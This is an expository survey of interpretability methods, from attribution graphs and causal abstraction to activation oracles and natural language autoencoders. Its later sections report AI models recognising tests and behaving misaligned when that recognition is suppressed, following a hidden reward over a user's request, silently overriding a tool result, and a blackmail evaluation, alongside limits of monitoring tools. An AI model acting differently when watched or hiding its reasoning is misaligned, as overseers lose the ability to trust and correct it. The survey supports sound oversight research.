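The biggest gap in the graphs is that they do not show why the model attends to particular words. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted this prediction, but not that the model attended to that word because it came after an earlier "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter in front of 1945 but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that frozen attention makes the graphs "essentially useless"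 in many such cases.

Error terms can hide the cause of an output. In one case, a model refused a scrambled-spelling request for malicious software. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can explain an answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar people switch them off. The researchers could see this only by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

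A cross-layer transcoder may even replace the model's real steps with different ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoder turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. In the Dallas case, a "Dallas" feature can contribute directly to late layers, so training may favor using it that way over keeping a separate "Texas" feature active. Lange and colleagues found only preliminary evidence of this in real language models. If it does happen, some of the direct influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" could be an artifact of the transcoder. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger because the swap tested it in the original model.

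### Attempts to explain attention

An attention score is the product of a query from the current position and a key from an earlier one. If both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. In the Aunt Sally example, a large term might pair "this word is Aunt" at the current position with "the word before was Aunt" at "Sally". With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 such pairs for every attention head. Kamath and colleagues added this decomposition to attribution graphs in 2025. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that this made progress but usually did not produce simple circuits, because the computation is spread over many heads.

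Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by training a model that is easier to understand. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform the task with every other part frozen at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with few or no zero weights) that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task.

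In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early feed-forward layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the final position, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Unlike an attribution graph, it shows why the head attends to the opening mark.

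Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It gives each opening bracket a positive value, averages this value over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If each opening bracket had a value of 1, two of them would give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore predicted that the full model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a surprising error before observing it is stronger evidence for the explanation than a good fit to the original examples.

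However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match frontier models. The circuits they interpreted were among the simplest, and each took a researcher about a day.

They also tried to explain dense models by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was smaller on a second task. Both tests used the same dense model, which had only four layers.

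Small circuits do not make the rest of a sparse model easy to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked a language model to describe when a given weight matters. They tested the description by removing the weight and restoring it only where the description applied. A description passed if this undid at least three quarters of the damage from removing the weight completely, and if restoring the weight only where the description did not apply undid at most a quarter. On new text, about 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had descriptions that reliably passed, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. Most of the remaining weights in the sparse model still have no short description that works. A passing description also shows only when a weight matters, not what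 it does.

### The dispute over full understanding

Researchers disagree about how much of a large model such methods could ever explain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic programs to open the black box and "understand all its pieces". Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He argues that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to distinguish hypotheses that are otherwise hard to tell apart.

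Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to share this goal. By the time of a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda had moved from hoping for complete reverse engineering to combining partial understanding with other techniques. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published later that year, his team writes that near-complete reverse engineering still feels "far out of reach". The team now chooses practical problems and measures progress on tasks with a clear result. The change came partly from its disappointing work on sparse autoencoders, where reconstruction scores improved but the team learned little from them about what the autoencoders were good for.

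*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic. Tests had found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become better at recognizing that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behavior appeared in about 8 percent of cases. This simple method required no circuit, and Nanda notes that it worked better than more complex methods. His team says that more researchers should take the practical approach, but does not call for ambitious work to stop.

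*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if interpretability research has to meet this standard and beat methods that never look inside the model, the projects that survive will be those that improve a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The objection has some force, because a method can be useful without explaining anything. But judging research by understanding alone is also risky, because nobody has agreed on how to measure understanding.

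Other critics think the goal is mistaken. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called it a "misguided quest" in the title of a May 2025 article. One reason, given by a commenter on Gao's post, is that AI systems absorb much of the world's detail, and no person can hold all of it in mind. The commenter also considers a weaker goal, in which a person could answer any particular question about the system given enough time.

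The evidence so far is mixed on the central question of whether a model's computation has a description short enough for people to use. The quotation-mark circuit fits in one diagram, but it comes from a small model trained to be simple. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues report that a faithful description of even a simple response apparently requires an overwhelmingly large graph. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Automated labeling could reduce the human work without shortening the description.

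Explaining a single output does not require settling this dispute. A partial graph can support a claim such as "the model used a representation of Texas" if an intervention on the original model confirms it. It is much weaker evidence that something played no part, because the missing step may lie in the attention patterns, an error term or an inactive feature. Lindsey and colleagues similarly conclude that if a safety audit using their method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

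## Testing whether a network follows a given algorithm

With circuit methods, researchers start from the network and try to describe what they find. They can also start from an algorithm and test whether the network follows it. For a network that adds three numbers a, b and c, the algorithm might be to add a and b first and then add c. A correct total is not evidence that the network adds in this order, because adding b and c first gives the same total.

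### Rules and automata from older networks

By the 1990s, researchers were fitting symbolic descriptions to trained networks. One such description is a decision tree that imitates a network's outputs, where each path is an if-then rule. Rule sets and decision trees are still the most common symbolic explanations in Stan's review.

Recurrent networks read one symbol at a time and update a vector called the state, so a finite automaton is a more natural description of them. An automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. To extract one, a researcher records the network's state after every symbol, groups similar vectors into clusters and treats each cluster as one state of the automaton. If the network checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s, there might be two clusters, "even so far" and "odd so far". Reading a 1 moves the network to the other cluster,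 and reading a 0 keeps it in the same cluster.

Both methods only match observations. Testing whether the network uses the "odd so far" state as the automaton does would require putting the network into that state and seeing what it does next.

### Swapping a variable's value

Causal abstraction turns this idea into a general test. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) starts with a hypothesized program and a map from each of its variables to a part of the network. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the program always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

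For the sum, the program first computes s = a + b and then outputs s + c. Suppose the map assigns s to a certain group of neurons. The test runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 7). It then repeats the base run with the group's activations replaced by those from the source run. This interchange intervention is a form of activation patching, but the program predicts exactly what the output should be:

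| What the swapped part holds | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | (4 + 5) + 3 | 12 |
| b + c | 1 + (5 + 7) | 13 |
| a + c | (4 + 7) + 2 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 4 + 5 + 7 | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |

Some inputs can't distinguish one candidate algorithm from another. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with the source input (4, 5, 6). With the base input (1, 2, 3), the predicted output after the swap is 12 whether the swapped value is a + b or b + c. The source (4, 5, 7) distinguishes a + b from b + c, but not b + c from a + c, so a proper test needs many pairs of inputs. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the program's.

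Even with a perfect score, the swapped part might hold a and b as separate numbers for a later layer to add, rather than their sum, because the output would be 12 either way. One could test for this by looking for a smaller piece of that part which changes only a when swapped, giving 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a check of this kind. A representation of whether one word entails another turned out to consist of representations of the individual words, but a representation of whether two objects were equal could not be broken down in this way.

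Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the three-number test on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add perfectly. They could swap each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, no pair fit perfectly, but a + b fit best, probably because when GPT-2 processes b, it can use a but not c, which comes later. The total a + b + c scored perfectly at every layer, even the early ones where the network had not yet added anything, because a part that holds all three numbers also passes that test.

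The team solved this by applying different programs to different inputs and leaving some inputs unexplained, which makes the description more accurate but less complete. Geiger and colleagues also tested a program on a harder task, judging the logical relation between two sentences. It only partly matched a BERT model that got about 88 percent of the answers right, and it did not match a simpler network that got 46 percent right.

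### Learning where a variable lies

Testing groups of neurons one after another is slow, and it fails if the network spreads a variable over neurons that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for directions in activation space instead. It swaps only the part of the activation that lies along k chosen directions:

new activation = h(base) + Rᵀ × [R × h(source) − R × h(base)]

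Here h is an activation and R is a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Training adjusts R so that the network's outputs after swaps match the program's as closely as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed.

Suppose two neurons hold a + b along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and c along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), and the network outputs the sum of the two values. The activation is (−0.6, 4.2) for the base input (1, 2, 3) and (−0.2, 11.4) for the source input (4, 5, 7). Replacing the base's a + b with the source's should give an output of 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping the first neuron gives about 5.9, and swapping the second gives about 16.1, so neither neuron alone holds a + b. Swapping the component along (0.6, 0.8) changes the base activation to (3, 9), and the output is 12.

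In the original method, the researcher has to choose k, the number of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studies the language model Alpaca, describes a version that learns k as well.

### Programs compiled into transformers

Nobody knows the correct algorithm for most trained networks, so it is hard to tell when a wrong hypothesis has passed the test. Researchers can avoid this problem by building networks from known programs. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward network does. Others select which positions to read from and average the values there, as an attention head does. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

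For example, a RASP program can compute what share of the characters so far are opening brackets. It gives each opening bracket the value 1 and every other character 0, then averages these values over the current and earlier positions. For the text "(()", the results are 1, 1 and 0.67. Tracr can implement the marking step in a feed-forward layer and the averaging step in an attention head, storing each variable in its own dimensions of the residual stream. If an interpretability method locates the average somewhere else, the researcher knows the method is wrong.

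Features overlap less in compiled networks than in trained ones, so a method that works on compiled networks may still fail on trained ones. An alternative is to train a network until it follows a chosen program. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does this by including interchange interventions in training.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also objects that benchmarks based on Tracr assume there is only one correct circuit, because they grade a circuit by how closely it matches the one the compiler built.

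### Many descriptions of one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total.

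Méloux and colleagues then started from programs instead of circuits. Many programs can compute XOR. One might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another might check for "first but not second" or "second but not first". The team tried two programs and found perfect matches for both, with 159 different mappings in all. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one either.

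The problem grew with network size, as the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. The median fell when the team trained one network on several logic gates at once, but did not clearly fall further beyond four gates. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so many descriptions can fit it. Fewer may fit a more demanding task, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

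Chen and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-2 on the "Mary and John" task, where the model must name the person who receives something. They searched for a set of connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4 percent of the total. Both always preferred the correct name, but they shared only 96 connections, while random sets of these sizes would share about 46. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

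The team concludes that several mechanisms for the task are active in the model at once. The evidence does not fully support this, because a circuit that works alone may behave differently when the rest of the network is running. Removing the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46.2 percent, even though more than 90 percent of the second circuit remained, so the second circuit cannot replace the first by itself.

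The amount of overlap also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. With another search method, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6 percent when the search aimed only for the right name, and by 34 percent when the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for all tokens. A stricter requirement removes some of the competing explanations, but far from all.

### When the map does the computing

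DAS normally requires the map to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm can fit any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

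In the sum example, each input leaves a distinct activation, so a flexible enough map can recover a, b and c from it and compute a + b itself. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the network output 12. A different map could do the same for b + c. Both programs would pass the test because the maps calculate the sums, even if the network calculates neither.

The same thing happened in experiments. The team used small invertible neural networks as maps and reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on the "Mary and John" task in language models with random weights, which could not do the task. However, the proof does not guarantee that training will find a suitable map. On an equality task, accuracy for one of the three programs stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map the team tried.

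The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that if we can match a program's states to a physical system's states almost freely, the claim that the system runs the program becomes trivial.

### Limits on the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that whether a system implements a program depends on which maps one accepts. They discuss a network that decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious program compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. No grouping of neurons matched this program, but the match appeared after rotating the network's activations.

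Sutter and Minder's results give this reply some support. In their largest Pythia model, rotations came close to a perfect match only after full training, while the most flexible maps matched at every stage. But simple maps can miss variables that a network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector, where no rotation can isolate it. They knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

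A linear map can also produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an invented rule that sentences about a man take "is" and sentences about a woman take "are". Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and later layers ignore it. The second is −0.5 for any singular subject, and the model writes "is" if it is negative and "are" if it is positive. The activations are then (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman", so the model writes "is" for both. Replacing the "man" activation's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of "woman" changes the activation to (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are", as the invented rule predicts. The diagonal combines the first number, which distinguishes the inputs, with the unrelated second number, which controls the output.

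If the second number started at −2, no rotation could raise it above zero, but a linear map that also stretches the space could. In the real models, rotations gave weak results, and adding a linear map on just two dimensions made the swaps much more effective.

The team found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1-8B. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 to the tens column. Other researchers had proposed that a model might store this carry as a variable. If so, replacing it with the 0 carried in 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly extended map could produce such changes, but removing the two dimensions it used lowered accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. The model apparently didn't need them to add, although the team notes that other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a part that is removed.

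### Tests on new inputs

Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and Minder's team used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed, which suggests that it had learned facts about particular names. But the carry map in Llama worked on additions it had not been trained on, so testing on new examples of the same kind is not always enough. It helps to also check that removing the variable harms the behavior it supposedly explains. Researchers can also use a program to predict errors on unusual inputs, as they did with the bracket circuit for long nested lists.

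### Whether there has to be one answer

Some researchers question whether an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could accept any description that lets them do so reliably. Chen and colleagues likewise regard each circuit they found as meaningful, but as one of many that can perform the task.

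This is reasonable for descriptions at different levels of detail. A layer can hold a and b separately and still behave as if it held their sum under every swap of the whole part. It is less convincing if the network adds a and b first in one description and b and c first in the other. Those are different claims about how the network reached its answer, even if both have passed every test so far. A useful next step is to look for a swap for which they predict different outputs. (4, 5, 7) provides one, but (4, 5, 6) does not.

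## Translating activations into text

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, someone must first propose the algorithm. A person puzzled by an output often has no hypothesis to test and would rather read what an activation contains. Several methods try to turn activations into words for this purpose.

### From the logit lens to activation oracles

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist described in 2020, treats an activation h from a middle layer as if it came from the last one. It applies the model's final steps directly:

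token scores = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step and U is the matrix that produces the logits. The method needs no training and returns a ranked list of tokens. Near the end of the Dallas prompt, for example, it might rank "Texas" highly in a middle layer and "Austin" in a later one. The method assumes that every layer represents a given token with the same direction, which is roughly true of late layers but not of early ones.

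A list of single tokens can't express a thought like "the user is probably not a native English speaker". Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) gets longer answers by putting the activation back into the model at the position of a placeholder word in a second prompt, then letting the model continue the text. This also needs no training, but the model was not trained to take its own activations as input. LatentQA (Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a copy of the model to answer questions about them. The training activations come from conversations in which the assistant was told, for example, to talk like a pirate, so the right answer to "What is the assistant's tone?" is known.

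In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples of three kinds. They used Pan's questions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a review is positive, and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations. The last task needs no labels, so any text will do. An oracle's prompt gives the layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question. After the second layer, the method adds each activation v to the vector h at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

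new vector = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

The oracles matched or beat earlier interpretability methods on four auditing tests, but their answers were often wrong. They also answered when they had little information, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian could say yes because that sounds plausible, without reading it from the activation.

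### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which need neither questions nor known answers. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations in a similar way, but it uses dictionary entries instead of English text.

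The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. The activation h, multiplied by a constant, replaces one token's vector in that prompt, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It processes the description inside its own fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction ĥ.

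Training begins with a warm start, because a plain copy of the model has never received a middle-layer activation as input and writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer. Claude Opus 4.5 read texts cut off at random points and summarized the features that a language model would likely use to predict the next token. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The summaries are one model's guesses about another's processing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they introduce unknown biases.

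Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations and receives a reward for each:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

In practice, the team applied a logarithm to the error. If one description of an activation leads to an error of 0.2 and another to an error of 0.4, training makes descriptions like the first more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to reduce its error on the verbalizer's descriptions.

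This reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. The two parts could develop a private code, and in early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. The team therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward:

penalty = β × average of log(probability of the text now ÷ its probability after the warm start)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is an average over texts that the current verbalizer writes. It is large when the verbalizer favors texts it would almost never have written right after the warm start, so penalizing a large divergence discourages gibberish. To check the descriptions for a hidden code, the team paraphrased them, shuffled their passages or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information lies in the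 ordinary meaning of the words.

The team measures reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, as Korznikov and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders. A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the squared error averages 0.15 and the activations' squared distance from their mean averages 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. The Claude NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning, so translating activations into English and back still lost 20 to 40 percent of the variance. Each NLA also reads only one layer.

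### Case studies in Claude

Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break, before the second line began, already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this plan mattered, the team edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the team added their difference Δ to the real activation at the line break:

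steered activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

With α large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the reconstruction from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

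Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the steering may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The team changed the description at one token so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded". Steering with the difference produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. The original even answers depend on small details of the prompt and apparently do not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

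The NLA was more useful when nobody knew what to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian even before the user's message mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. Transcripts that ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish showed the same pattern. These descriptions led the team to suspect that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Retraining without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the behavior.

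In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer before calling the tool and then used its own result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still processing the question.

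The team also used NLAs to look for signs that Claude suspected a test without saying so. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports a rate of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding, although Claude never stated a suspicion there. The rate was 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1 percent in real conversations that users had agreed to share. It rose when the team steered the model toward a direction linked to being tested, and fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic.

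These percentages don't measure how strongly Claude believed it was being tested, because the rule of counting any one of 50 tokens is arbitrary. The method also missed clear cases in a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer. Claude voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, and even descriptions right next to those statements didn't mention it. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that merely registers an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes. The results are good evidence that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it believes it is being tested.

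### Invented details

The description of the rabbit couplet also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of false claims about the input substantial, and found that it stayed roughly flat during training.

Most of these errors are still related to the subject. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description also harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. This evidence covers only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the prompt.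 No similar record exists for checking a claim that the model was trying to avoid detection, and such claims could be wrong more often.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce the errors by using Claude Opus 4.8 to reward true claims and penalize false ones. Applying this reward throughout training reduced false claims but made the descriptions vague and hedged. Applying it only in a short final phase made the claims considerably more accurate and only slightly vaguer. But the reward ignored claims that Opus could not check, including those about the model's inner state, so the improvement may not extend to them.

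### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argued in October 2026 that successful reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, not that it explains what the activation does. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor to find the activation, deleting the second part or replacing it with a false account of the activation's purpose would not change the score. In practice, the second part would probably change the reconstruction slightly, and the score would then depend on whether that change brought the reconstruction closer to the original vector, regardless of whether the second part was true.

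Because the two parts train together, a systematically false description could score perfectly. If the verbalizer wrote "mouse" for every rabbit and the reconstructor always reconstructed the rabbit activation from "mouse", the mistake would not lower the score. The warm start makes such a swap unlikely, and the rhyme experiment is evidence against it, since changing the description to "mouse" led the model to write about a mouse.

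Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words had the predicted effects, but they credit this to the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They also think the experiments don't settle what the activations do. In the even-number case, the activation might represent a belief about the reward, the content of the instructions or a tendency toward certain answers, and steering would have a similar effect whichever it was. The added vector could also work like an extra sentence in the prompt. The experiment would then show how the model responds to new information, not why it gave its original answer.

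Other findings support the distinction. Chalnev independently developed a similar method whose descriptions, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a math problem or to reveal when a passage was written. Even so, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes the reconstruction score as the main criterion that users of these tools apply.

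The argument is right about the score, but the descriptions can still suggest hypotheses, and interventions can test some of them. Šekrst and Geld propose editing a single claim in a description, checking whether the reconstruction changes and, if it does, steering the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. They worry that no independent check exists for hidden aims or suspicions, the cases where people most want one. That seems slightly too pessimistic. Steering can't confirm that "aim" is the right word for what changed, but it can refute a claim about a hidden aim if the behavior does not change as the claim predicts.

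### What the descriptions add to the text

A verbalizer might also reconstruct the prompt from the activation and comment on that, in which case one could read the prompt instead. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks, the descriptions contained only information that a model could get from the input text. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and gave their oracles activations from prompts that contained only a name. On open models, the oracles named details such as the person's favorite food about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for untrained copies, so some of the information came from the model's weights. But when asked directly, the fine-tuned models answered such questions correctly more than 80 percent of the time.

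Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a more capable model could use. The descriptions help show what Qwen had picked up, but someone who only wanted to know the writer's native language could ask a stronger model.

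For explaining an output, it matters more whether a description shows what would have changed that output. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment in which several of these tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. In their own test, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after seeing a misleading mark next to one option, and a judge had to tell from the description whether the mark had caused the error. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. If so, rerunning the model without the mark is a better way to find out whether the mark caused the error.

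In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) question whether trained tools reveal more than their own training data. They stored 26 million activations with the texts that produced them and let a language model search for the nearest matches to a new activation. The model named a theme that the matching texts shared, removed the corresponding direction from the activation and searched again. On a test of listing a passage's main concepts, this method covered about 1.6 times as much as an activation oracle, without any training. Unlike an oracle, it also returned the matching texts, so a reader could check them. However, the test measures how well a method recovers the subject of a passage, and gives less evidence about whether it can find something the passage does not contain.

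NLAs require a lot of computation, which limits their use in practice. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each activation requires a description of about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an auditor has to choose which tokens to describe and may miss the relevant ones. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that developers can reuse an NLA after lightly fine-tuning the model for three of the four models they tested. Reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

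### Representations a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the logit lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens corrects for the way directions change between layers. It measures how much a small change in an activation h(t) at one layer changes the final vectors at the same position and later ones, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

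J = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

token scores = softmax(U · norm(J · h))

Suppose later layers turn the direction (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the output matrix maps (0, 1) to "soccer". For the activation (1, 0), the logit lens gives "soccer" a raw score of 0. The Jacobian lens first converts the activation to (0, 1) and gives a score of 1. A high score means that, averaged over many contexts, the activation tends to make the model output the word now or later.

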